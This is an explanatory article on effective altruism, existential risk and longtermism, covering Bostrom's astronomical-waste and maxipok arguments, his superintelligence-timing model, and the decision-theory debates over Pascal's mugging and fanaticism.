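# Existential risk advocacy in effective altruism and its influence on AI policy

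## Effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism defined

Effective altruism is a philosophy and social movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and then act on what they find. The movement began in about 2011, and Oxford philosophers were among its founders. Much of its early work directed donations to low-cost, well-tested health charities in poor countries. Some members came to argue that preventing human extinction, and other disasters from which humanity could never recover, deserves priority even when such disasters are unlikely. Many people who accept that argument now worry most about artificial intelligence. They have taken their case to AI companies and governments, and by 2026 it was the subject of open political conflict in the United States.

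In the encyclopedia entry *Effective Altruism*, the philosophers Pummer and MacAskill (2019) describe effective altruism as a project with an intellectual half (finding out how to do the most good) and a practical half (trying to do it). MacAskill is one of the movement's founders. Pummer and MacAskill write that effective altruists should pursue the most good "without violating constraints", such as the duties not to lie, steal or harm people. They also reject the common equation of effective altruism with utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right only if no available alternative would produce more well-being. Under utilitarianism, doing the most good is required of everyone, but an effective altruist can believe that giving to charity is optional and still want each donation to do as much good as possible.

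Effective altruists provisionally define "good" as well-being, and they count everyone's well-being equally, whatever a person's race, nationality or distance from the donor. This impartiality leads donors to give abroad. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, charities that distribute insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500, while governments in rich countries typically spend over $1 million to save one life at home. Pummer and MacAskill leave open whether impartiality also covers animals or people who do not exist yet. Much of the argument over existential risk depends on whether it covers future people.

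### How effective altruists choose causes

Most donors pick a cause because it has touched their own lives. Effective altruists try to compare causes first, on three criteria:

- Importance: how many individuals the problem affects, and how badly.
- Neglectedness: how little money and effort already go into it.
- Tractability: how much progress additional resources would bring.

Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* states the criteria in this form. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder linked to the movement.

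A more exact version comes from a careers-advice organisation, in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It defines the criteria so that multiplying them gives the good that one more dollar does:

good per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Importance here is the good that comes from solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases those resources, so it is higher for problems with less funding. When the three are multiplied, the shares and percentages cancel, leaving good per dollar.

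Coefficient Giving reports that cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but attracts about 100 times as much research funding, over $80 billion a year compared with $800 million. Measured by deaths, cancer is eight times as important, but an extra dollar increases tuberculosis funding by a percentage 100 times larger. If doubling research funding would solve the same share of either problem, the dollar does 12.5 times as much good in tuberculosis (100 ÷ 8). A donor who still prefers cancer research has to believe that doubling its funding would solve at least 12.5 times as large a share of the problem as doubling tuberculosis funding would.

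Researchers can look up deaths and budgets, but they have to forecast tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls typically the hardest factor to score. Coefficient Giving now gives tractability somewhat less weight than in its early years and importance significantly more. This change favours very large problems that have no proven remedy yet, including most existential risks.

Where success is uncertain, effective altruists usually fall back on expected value: take the value of each possible outcome, multiply it by its probability, and add up the results. Suppose malaria kills 1,000 people a year in some district. Bednets would certainly save 100 of them. A new vaccine has a 10% chance of saving all 1,000 and a 90% chance of saving nobody. The vaccine's expected value is

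(0.1 × 1,000) + (0.9 × 0) = 100 lives,

exactly the same as the nets. 80,000 Hours scores projects this way, while conceding that someone averse to risk may not find the two equally valuable.

The same arithmetic applies to probabilities far below 10%. If the probability falls to one in a million and the number of lives at stake rises in proportion, the expected value is unchanged. Pummer and MacAskill discuss the objection that effective altruism must therefore rank some very long shots above saving thousands of people almost for certain. They reply that effective altruists disagree about how to calculate expected value and how to weigh future people, and that working out the answers is part of the project. This reply leaves the definition of effective altruism intact, but it does not help a donor choose between the long shot and saving the thousands.

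### Existential risk, extinction and global catastrophe

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and how severely. He reserved the term "existential risk" for the most widespread and severe, where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom wrote that a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, would be horrific, but that humanity could eventually recover from either, so neither counts as an existential risk.

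Why not simply say "extinction"? Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tried to build a definition on that word and had to keep repairing it. Humanity will die out some day whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can be the worry. If our descendants evolved into a different species and flourished, nothing terrible would have happened, so the definition cannot depend on *Homo sapiens* as such. And after all the repairs it still leaves out cases that seem about as bad:

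- A nuclear war or pandemic reduces the survivors to subsistence, and advanced civilisation never re-emerges.
- A totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take control of the whole world for good.
- Extreme climate change permanently and massively shrinks the number of people the Earth can support.

In each of these people go on living, but most of what the future could have held is gone.

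Whether nuclear war is an existential risk depends largely on whether survivors would recover. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) wrote that survivors might well rebuild even after a complete collapse of civilisation. Anyone who calls nuclear war an existential risk must therefore explain why survivors would fail to rebuild, or how the war would kill everyone.

The tyranny case raises a different difficulty, because nobody can observe whether a regime is permanent. People living just after a worldwide takeover might have good reason to think the regime would last forever, yet it might fall in fifty years. Greaves therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value. A takeover then qualifies if it destroys enough of the value one could reasonably have expected from the future, even if humanity later recovers by luck.

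Bostrom's later definition of existential risk is broader than many readers assume, because extinction is only one of its four classes. Another is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", meaning something close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that is feasible. Read literally, this includes a peaceful and contented world that stayed forever at a little above today's technology. Many people would not consider that a catastrophe, and they could accept all of Bostrom's probabilities while disagreeing with him about what makes a future good.

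A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. Authors set very different thresholds for what counts. Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, cites a low threshold of roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, from a book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. COVID-19 killed over 21 million people by the count in *Effective altruism in depth*, more than twice the number of deaths required, but came nowhere near ending civilisation.

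American law defines existential risk more narrowly than philosophers do. Definitions that Congress added to the U.S. Code (2022) limit the term to the potential for human extinction, and define global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. The legal definition of existential risk therefore excludes a permanent world tyranny, which philosophers would count as an existential catastrophe.

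| Case | Extinction (the meaning of "existential" in US law) | Existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense | Global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | No | No | Only at a low threshold |
| Nuclear war that kills billions, followed by recovery | No | No | Yes |
| Nuclear war that kills billions, with no recovery ever | No | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent world tyranny, imposed with little killing | No | Yes | Not by number of deaths |
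| Premature death of all humans, with no successors | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two people who give different odds of "existential catastrophe" may therefore agree about the world and be using different rows of this table.

### Longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. MacAskill and another Oxford philosopher, Toby Ord, coined the word around 2017. The usual argument for it has three premises: future people matter as much as people alive today, there could be vastly more of them, and what people do now can affect how well they live or whether they live at all.

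Strong longtermism is the view that the long-term future is the most important moral priority, while on the weaker view it is one of several. Someone who holds the weaker view can comfortably divide a budget between malaria and pandemic prevention. A strong longtermist has to weigh the malaria spending against projects that might affect every later generation, and the children it saves this year will rarely be enough to justify it.

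The scoring table that 80,000 Hours published for its importance criterion shows how much a longtermist perspective can affect a ranking. Its staff, who take this perspective, gave the same score to curing cancer as to cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1%. They described such exchange rates as extremely uncertain and very sensitive to value judgements. The case for these rates rests on estimates of how many people might live in the future, which Bostrom began to calculate in the early 2000s.

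Longtermism and concern about existential risk often occur together, but a person can hold either without the other. Someone who gives no thought to distant generations can want to prevent extinction because it would kill everyone now alive. A longtermist might decide that better political institutions or faster economic growth would do more for the future than trying to prevent any particular catastrophe.

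Philosophers disagree about how bad extinction would be beyond the deaths it involved. On the total view of population ethics, the goodness of the world is the sum of well-being across all lives ever lived, so losing the future would be an enormous loss. "Person-affecting" views tie good and bad to effects on particular people, and on some of these it is much less clear that never being born wrongs or harms anyone. Greaves also mentions doubters who give preventing suffering strong priority over creating happiness, and others who think humans damage other species so much that an early extinction would be an improvement. She points out that even these doubters would probably want a term for disasters such as a permanent tyranny.

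### "AI safety" and "AI ethics"

"AI safety" and "AI ethics" commonly refer to two research communities. AI safety has focused on catastrophic and future risks, especially the risk that people will build AI systems they cannot control. AI ethics has focused on harms that already occur, such as surveillance, biased decisions about jobs or credit, and the mistreatment of workers who prepare data for AI systems.

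Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, explain why the labels "ethics" and "safety" both mislead. Effective altruism and longtermism are positions in moral philosophy, so concern about extinction is also an ethical concern. And if "safety" means only protection from extinction, it excludes the safety of people misidentified by biased police software. The alternative labels "near-term" and "long-term" also mislead, because bias will not disappear in a few years and uncontrolled AI systems could cause serious harm within ten.

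Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems should count as AI safety, whether it concerns privacy or terrorism. They observe that many safety researchers already define their field in roughly this way, yet treat work on bias or misinformation as marginal. The boundary matters because it affects whose research gets funded and whom politicians consult as experts. A drawback of the wider definition is that it leaves no short name for the people who work specifically on catastrophe, who form a community with its own funders and training programmes.

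Bristow and colleagues trace much of the divide between the camps to a factual question, whether continued progress will eventually make it possible to build autonomous systems that nobody can control. Safety researchers generally think it will, while ethics researchers tend to regard this as negligibly likely in the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. The camps also differ in their values. The safety camp leans toward protecting the greatest number of people, including future people, and the ethics camp toward protecting those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Bristow and colleagues present these as stereotypes that many individual researchers do not fit. Neither camp trusts AI companies to regulate themselves, and both support many of the same policies.

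### Overlapping groups

Effective altruists, longtermists and AI safety researchers are distinct groups that overlap heavily. Much of effective altruism has nothing to do with AI. The Against Malaria Foundation, which effective altruist donors support, has distributed over 500 million bednets, according to *Effective altruism in depth*. Other effective altruists campaign for farm animals, and have helped win more than 2,500 corporate commitments to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

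Many people fear an AI catastrophe without owing the idea to effective altruism. The best-known examples are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind modern AI and began to warn publicly of catastrophe after decades of building the technology. Newcomers to the field may increasingly resemble them. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes that many people now join AI safety because they care about AI, and that it is becoming a separate movement. Olvera bases this on acquaintances rather than a survey.

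Effective altruists are hard to count. Pummer and MacAskill suggest that being one may be purely a matter of degree, and that a person can qualify without joining the community or hearing of it. But counting those who work in a ministry or an AI company requires a criterion, such as a grant, a job, a donation pledge or self-description.

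## The argument from future generations, 2002 to 2013

The case for putting existential risk first grew out of a comparison that Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, made on the closing pages of a long book about ethics and personal identity. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to consider three outcomes:

- Peace.
- A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
- A nuclear war that kills 100%.

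Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two differences is larger. He expected most people to choose the one between peace and 99%, which accounts for nearly all the deaths. He believed that the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater". Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If some people survived, humanity might lose only a small part of its possible history, whereas extinction would also prevent everything that could have come afterwards.

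Parfit correctly guessed how most people would answer. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reported on research that put versions of his comparison to 1,251 members of the British public. In the basic version, where the lesser catastrophe killed 80% of people, fewer than a quarter of respondents thought the step from that catastrophe to extinction was greater than the step from no catastrophe to that one. Almost 80% of participants believed that extinction would be bad, but apparently more because of the deaths than because of the lost future.

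Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of the happiness that future people would have had. People who care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, the arts and progress toward a just world would regret the loss of future achievements. Only the utilitarians have a reason to multiply the loss by the number of future people, as Bostrom later did.

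In the 2002 paper that introduced the term "existential risk", Bostrom argued that societies have learned to handle epidemics and wars by living through many of them, but that they cannot learn to handle extinction this way. He complained that scholars had done more work on the life-habits of the dung fly than on existential risks. He listed ways humanity could die out suddenly, in rough order of probability, starting with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules). The possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off came third, and a badly programmed superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, came fourth.

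*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres's history of the field, describes its first wave as explicitly transhumanist. Members of that wave hoped that technology would let people overcome their biological limits. This hope helps explain why Bostrom counted a failure to develop advanced technology as a disaster in its own right.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003) put numbers on the lost future in *Astronomical Waste*, a seven-page article about what humanity forfeits by settling space later rather than sooner. He started with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has roughly 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). A civilisation with advanced nanotechnology might build a planet-sized computer at each star and get 10⁴² operations per second out of it. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, or fewer. If computers can run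 minds, the supercluster could therefore support

(10¹³ × 10⁴²) ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds

at any one time. Allow each of them a century, and every century of delay forfeits about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ lives per second.

For readers who doubt that a computer could ever run a mind, Bostrom gave a more cautious figure that assumes only biological humans. If ten billion (10¹⁰) people could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean losing more than ten trillion (10¹³) lives. Both figures assume that these lives would be worth living. Bostrom thought this a modest assumption, since people commonly judge present lives worthwhile and a civilisation able to settle the stars could probably do at least as well.

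Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly, because a delay loses only a small part of the future and an existential catastrophe loses all of it. If the resources of space last a billion years and a settled civilisation produces the same value in each of them, a one-year delay loses a billionth of the total. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point adds 1% of the total in expectation, equal to the value of 10 million years of settlement. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom put the acceptable delay for such a reduction at "over 10 million years". By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worth accepting if it lowers the risk by one millionth of a percentage point.

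This last step depends only on how long the future lasts compared with the delay, not on the number of stars. The answer would be the same for a billion people who never left Earth. Doubt about whether humanity will last anything like a billion years therefore affects this step, but doubt about space travel does not. Bostrom concluded that for standard utilitarians "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk.

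### Maxipok and very small reductions in risk

In 2002, Bostrom proposed a rule for acting on such concerns. The rule, which he called maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He restated it in 2013 in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*.

Taken alone, maxipok is a very blunt rule. A war that killed billions would count as OK if civilisation eventually recovered. A mediocre future would count the same as a wonderful one, unless it fell so far short as to be an existential catastrophe itself. Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb "at best", for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole, and accepted that there are other moral aims.

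Maxipok also differs from the better-known rule of maximin, under which people choose the action with the best worst case. No action can rule out extinction, so extinction is the worst case for every action. Under maximin, people would therefore act as if the world were about to end, which Bostrom joked meant they should start partying.

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom estimated how many lives are at stake. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, the future contains 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. His totals were much larger if humanity spreads into space. The last column of the table below shows each total multiplied by 10⁻⁸, which is one millionth of one percentage point.

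| Who lives in the future | Potential lives | Expected lives gained by cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Biological humans on Earth only | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ (100 million) |
| Biological humans throughout the reachable universe | 10³² | 10²⁴ |
| Minds run on computers | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁴ |

Even on the most conservative assumption, then, a minute reduction in risk is worth a hundred times as much as saving a million people. Bostrom also gave the 10⁵² figure only a 1% chance of being right. Even then, he calculated, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His figures actually multiply out to 10³⁰, ten billion times more. The error makes no practical difference, since either number far exceeds the good a charity could do for people alive today.

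That insensitivity is a good reason to be wary of the method. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, recalls that he discussed the Earth-only figure in a 2016 book and was "extremely uneasy" that politicians might take it literally as a guide to policy. Häggström takes existential risk seriously and regards Bostrom as one of the biggest influences on his thinking about AI. Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote that adding up value runs into unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances. Philosophers call the problem of small chances "Pascal's mugging".

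### The premises and their critics

The argument needs five premises:

- People who do not exist yet count as much as people alive now.
- Other things equal, it is better if more people live good lives.
- Value adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
- A life counts the same whenever it is lived.
- What people do now can change the odds of catastrophe, and they can tell in which direction.

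On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so people who are never born lose nothing by extinction. Parfit showed that this view has a problem even in cases that don't involve extinction. Suppose a community chooses a cheap energy policy over a safer one, and the cheap policy causes a deadly catastrophe two centuries later. The policy also changes how people live, which changes who meets whom and which children are born. The victims of the catastrophe would therefore never have existed under the safer policy. If their lives were worth living until the catastrophe, the cheap policy was worse for none of them, yet almost everyone would call the choice wrong.

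Parfit called this the non-identity problem. He could not say which principle explains why such choices are wrong. He remarked that it would be better if the people who decide about nuclear energy did not hear of the problem, because they would choose better if they falsely believed that their victims would be worse off. His argument makes it hard to ignore future people altogether, but it does not settle whether there is any reason to create more of them.

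Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, approaches that question by considering a third child she could have had but didn't. Few people would say that the child's absence is a loss comparable to a death, even if the child would have been happy. Antinatalists, whom Roberts also discusses, believe that it is wrong to create people at all, and that humanity is obliged to let itself die out even if later generations would be perfectly well off.

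Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, argues both sides in Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths*. For one side, he imagines everyone who exists or ever could exist standing in one place, more than 99.999% of them potential people. Someone alive today has to tell this crowd whether they will prevent up to 10,000 untimely deaths now or make a tiny cut in extinction risk that would help about 100 million of its members. The crowd would presumably prefer the cut in extinction risk. But the thought experiment treats potential people as if they were already there and waiting, so someone who thinks that the third child lost nothing will not accept it.

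The total view, which adds up well-being across all lives, gives Bostrom the premise he needs. It also implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. Averaging well-being instead has consequences that Parfit considered absurd. He looked for a theory, which he called "Theory X", that would avoid all these results, and admitted that he had not found it. People therefore have a good reason to reject the total view but no agreed replacement for it.

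Bostrom thought extinction could be uniquely bad even without the total view. In 2013 he quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Bostrom also suggested that each generation might have a duty to pass on what it inherited from its ancestors. These are good reasons to care whether humanity survives, but they can't be used to calculate that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives.

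Another way to resist the large numbers is to deny that value keeps adding up. Perhaps the future is good partly because of its variety, and the trillionth life adds less variety than the thousandth. Bostrom replied in 2003 that his conclusion holds as long as some significant part of value keeps adding up. A critic could go further and put a ceiling on the value of additional happy lives. Parfit objected that hardly anyone would put a ceiling on the badness of suffering. Beyond a certain population size, extra happy lives would then add nothing, while every extra miserable life would still make things worse. A huge world could count as bad because of a very small proportion of miserable people, even if everyone else flourished.

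The dispute over discounting affects the numbers more. Economists give future benefits less weight, partly for reasons that any longtermist can accept, such as the chance that humanity won't survive to enjoy them. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, allowed for a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, or 9.5% over a century. (If that risk never fell, humanity would last only 1,000 years on average, a difficulty that the philosopher David Thorstad later quantified.) "Pure time preference", which means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later, is more controversial. At a constant discount rate of 1% a year, the entire future is worth about 100 times the present year. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth then count for about as much as a billion present lives, and cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point gains the equivalent of ten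 lives instead of 100 million.

At the same 1%, however, pure time preference implies that one life today outweighs about 20,000 lives a thousand years from now, and its defenders have to explain why the date of a life should matter so much. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that some discounting would not change his conclusion. This is true if the rate is tiny or falls toward zero over time, but a constant 1% removes nearly all the value of a future that lasts billions of years.

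Even if a reader accepts the argument's claims about value, it still requires that people can reduce the risk and know that they are reducing it. Asteroids are the easy case because astronomers can find the dangerous ones and any state with a space industry could build a defence. With other risks, it can be hard to judge whether an action raises or lowers the risk, and the high stakes don't make this easier. If lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives, a well-meant action that raises it by the same amount does equally great harm.

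Bostrom himself warned in 2013 that people could exploit speculative threats to justify aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or limits on civil liberties, which could easily increase existential risk. An example he gave in 2002 shows how far the reasoning can go. If a country refused to join controls on a form of nanotechnology able to destroy the biosphere, and persuasion failed, he wrote, other states should be ready to attack it, even if it had not begun any violence. His main answer to the uncertainty is to study the risks and keep humanity's options open in the meantime. This is sensible, but it supports a research programme more clearly than it supports any particular law.

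### If only existing people count

In 2003 Bostrom also considered the view that the loss of possible future lives does not count. On that view, extinction would be bad because it would cut short the lives of the six billion people then alive, by an average of perhaps 40 years each. He put this in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease, and called reducing existential risk "a very important but not completely dominating concern". Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would save 60 of those lives in expectation, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what it costs. Later writers made the case to governments based on the benefits to living citizens.

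Bostrom added that there might be at least a 1% chance that some people now alive will see technology that halts ageing. They would gain an enormous amount, but only if the technology arrived before they died. He wrote that a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, while someone concerned with existing people has to balance the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age.

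Twenty-three years later he calculated that balance for AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching immediately, rather than never, raises life expectancy if

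(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the hoped-for gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Besides launching now or never, Bostrom modelled waiting while researchers make the technology safer. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best choice under his formula is to launch at once, because too many people would die of other causes while the risk barely fell. If safety work removes 10% a year, the best delay is about nine years, and the launch would still carry a 19% chance of killing everyone. If it removes 90% a year, the best delay is under two years.

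In most of Bostrom's models, the best delays to superintelligence are modest. Very long delays are best mainly when the initial risk is very high and safety work makes slow but real progress. Pure time preference usually lengthens the best delay, since it shrinks the value of centuries of extra life, but it can shorten it if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. Bostrom expected safety research to go fastest once researchers had the finished system to study, so he suggested building it quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, an approach he called "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He stopped short of recommending a policy, and listed many ways a pause could go wrong, such as pushing development into secret or military programmes.

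Häggström was appalled, and objected that most people care about more than their own well-being and that few, if asked, would accept even a 1% risk of annihilation for a chance to live to 1,000. He would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom "says not a word" about. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, saying that existing people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. The model also gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people with 1,400 years each for the rest, though most people would see a moral difference.

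Bostrom replied in the same discussion that he would not argue that an exclusive concern with living people is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He wanted to know what follows from one view that might form part of a more plausible whole. He said that his papers from 2001 to 2013 had done the same for the impersonal view, which counts all possible future people and is even further from how governments make decisions. Häggström found the exclusive concern with living people "very uncharacteristic" of Bostrom, though Bostrom had already recognised in 2003 that it favours speed.

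Bostrom had also planned to analyse the timing of superintelligence from the impersonal view. In a note at the top of the online text of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he had set this aside for future work "which might never get done".

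## Tiny probabilities and huge stakes, 2007 to 2023

Bostrom's calculations give small probabilities no special treatment. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, show why this is troubling with a choice between two options:

- Save 1,000 lives for certain.
- Take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸) lives, and otherwise save nobody.

The gamble offers a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁸ lives. In expectation it saves one million, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But anyone who takes it will almost certainly save nobody, and the 1,000 people the safe option would have saved will die.

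### Pascal's mugging

The problem takes its popular name from *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people. That number takes six characters to write in a mathematical shorthand, but it has more digits than there are atoms in the known universe. The threat is absurdly improbable, but a stranger can always name a far larger number by adding another character. This makes the story only slightly more complicated and so, on standard ways of assigning probabilities, only slightly less likely. The stakes therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky would not have paid, but admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain why not. He worried that an AI built to follow such calculations would lack the human instinct to dismiss the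 threat.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaced the threat in the story with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the man has magic powers and will keep his word. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected value of the offer is 100 happy days, which is more than the wallet's contents are worth to him, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

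Arguments for reducing existential risk can, like Pascal's mugging, multiply a tiny probability by a vast payoff and base the decision on the product, but they can differ from it in other ways. Pascal's only evidence is the word of a man who profits from being believed and who names the reward after hearing the odds. The estimate that an asteroid over 10 km wide has a 1 in 150 million chance of hitting the Earth in the next century does not depend on anyone's promise. The probability of successfully reducing a risk need not be tiny either, at least for a government with billions to spend. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 blog post, complains that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines low probabilities with huge stakes.

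Part of the problem remains even without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and argues only from plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it. Someone who refuses to buy the pint but donates to asteroid defence has to explain why the two cases differ.

Pascal could reply that some other stranger might reward him for keeping his wallet. A similar reply works well against Pascal's original wager on the existence of God, because one can imagine a rival god for every god. Yudkowsky pointed out that here the opposing possibilities would have to cancel exactly, because any small difference between them would still be multiplied by the enormous number. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell's (2022) sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates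 of expected value, since a calculation that favors handing a wallet to a self-proclaimed wizard is more likely than most to contain an error.

### The dilemma of fanaticism

Fanaticism, in decision theory, is the view that a large enough prize can justify a gamble at any odds. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines it as the claim that for any probability *ε* above zero and any finite value *v*, a chance *ε* of getting some finite value *V* is better than getting *v* for certain. Expected value theory implies this whenever value has no upper limit, because *V* only has to exceed *v* ÷ *ε*. In Greaves and MacAskill's choice, *v* ÷ *ε* is 1,000 ÷ 10⁻¹², or a quadrillion, so the gamble has the higher expected value when more than a quadrillion lives are at stake.

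Most people find this very hard to accept, but the alternatives are also unattractive. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a devil who offers a dying person a long series of trades. The same method works for the 1,000 lives. Suppose someone who can save 1,000 people for certain is offered a 99.9% chance of saving 10,000 instead. That looks like an excellent trade. Each further trade multiplies the number of lives by ten and makes success 0.1% less likely. After about 27,600 trades, the chance of saving anybody is less than one in a trillion.

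If every trade is an improvement, it seems that the last gamble must be better than the 1,000 lives. Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three ways to respond:

- Accept the last gamble, which they call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Refuse a trade somewhere along the way, even if it would multiply the lives saved by any number you like for a minute increase in risk. They call this timidity.
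- Deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

Timidity has odd consequences, even though it sounds like ordinary caution. The simplest timid theory puts a ceiling on the value of saving lives. How close the world already is to that ceiling can then depend on how many happy people lived in distant galaxies long ago. If enough of them did, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would have only trivial value. Beckstead and Thomas find that every timid theory has a problem with this kind of dependence on distant events, though it can take a less crude form.

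Wilkinson similarly objects that someone who rejects fanaticism may have to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived before choosing between two charities, even though neither charity can help the Egyptians. Wilkinson adds that such a person may choose the safe option while knowing that they would prefer the gamble after further research, whatever it revealed.

He answers the intuition that fanaticism is crazy by citing evidence that people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1 million chance. This is a good reason to distrust snap judgements about one-in-a-trillion chances, but less reason to overrule a judgement that people keep after understanding the arithmetic.

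Other philosophers have answered these arguments. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, found that the general principles behind them, about ignoring distant events and anticipating what one would learn, are inconsistent with fanaticism. Restricting the principles can repair the arguments, but then it is less clear why anyone should accept the restricted versions. Jacob Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, defends the common-sense view that some gambles are too unlikely to take, but Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nobody can keep the common-sense intuitions in full generality. The dispute is unresolved, and some respected philosophers would agree with a reader who would save the 1,000 people.

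### Ignoring small probabilities

The most direct way to justify saving the 1,000 is to treat any sufficiently small probability as zero. Monton (2019), in *How to avoid maximizing expected utility*, calls this "Nicolausian discounting", after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. If the threshold is one in a billion, the one-in-a-trillion chance counts for nothing and the safe option is better.

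With a threshold of one in a billion, however, a chance of saving a quintillion lives is worth about a billion lives in expectation if it is just above the threshold, and nothing if it is just below. No measurement could distinguish the two chances, and nobody has a good reason for setting the threshold at one in a billion rather than one in ten billion.

Ignoring tiny probabilities also gives different answers depending on how finely one describes the outcomes. Saving 1,000 lives for certain can happen in countless ways, depending on which people survive and how long they live. Each detailed version may have a probability below one in a billion, and someone who ignored them all would conclude that the safe option is worthless too. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that any method of ignoring remote possibilities has this weakness.

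Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair called tail discounting. It ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at either end whose combined probability falls below the threshold, except to break ties. The safe option keeps its value because the chance of saving at least 1,000 people is 100%, however finely the outcomes are described. Beckstead and Thomas still reject the repaired theory as an extreme kind of timidity. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of discounting, including this one, either leads back to fanatical verdicts or makes a person prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

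None of this shows that people should take the gamble, but anyone who uses a threshold as a rough rule should expect silly answers in some cases.

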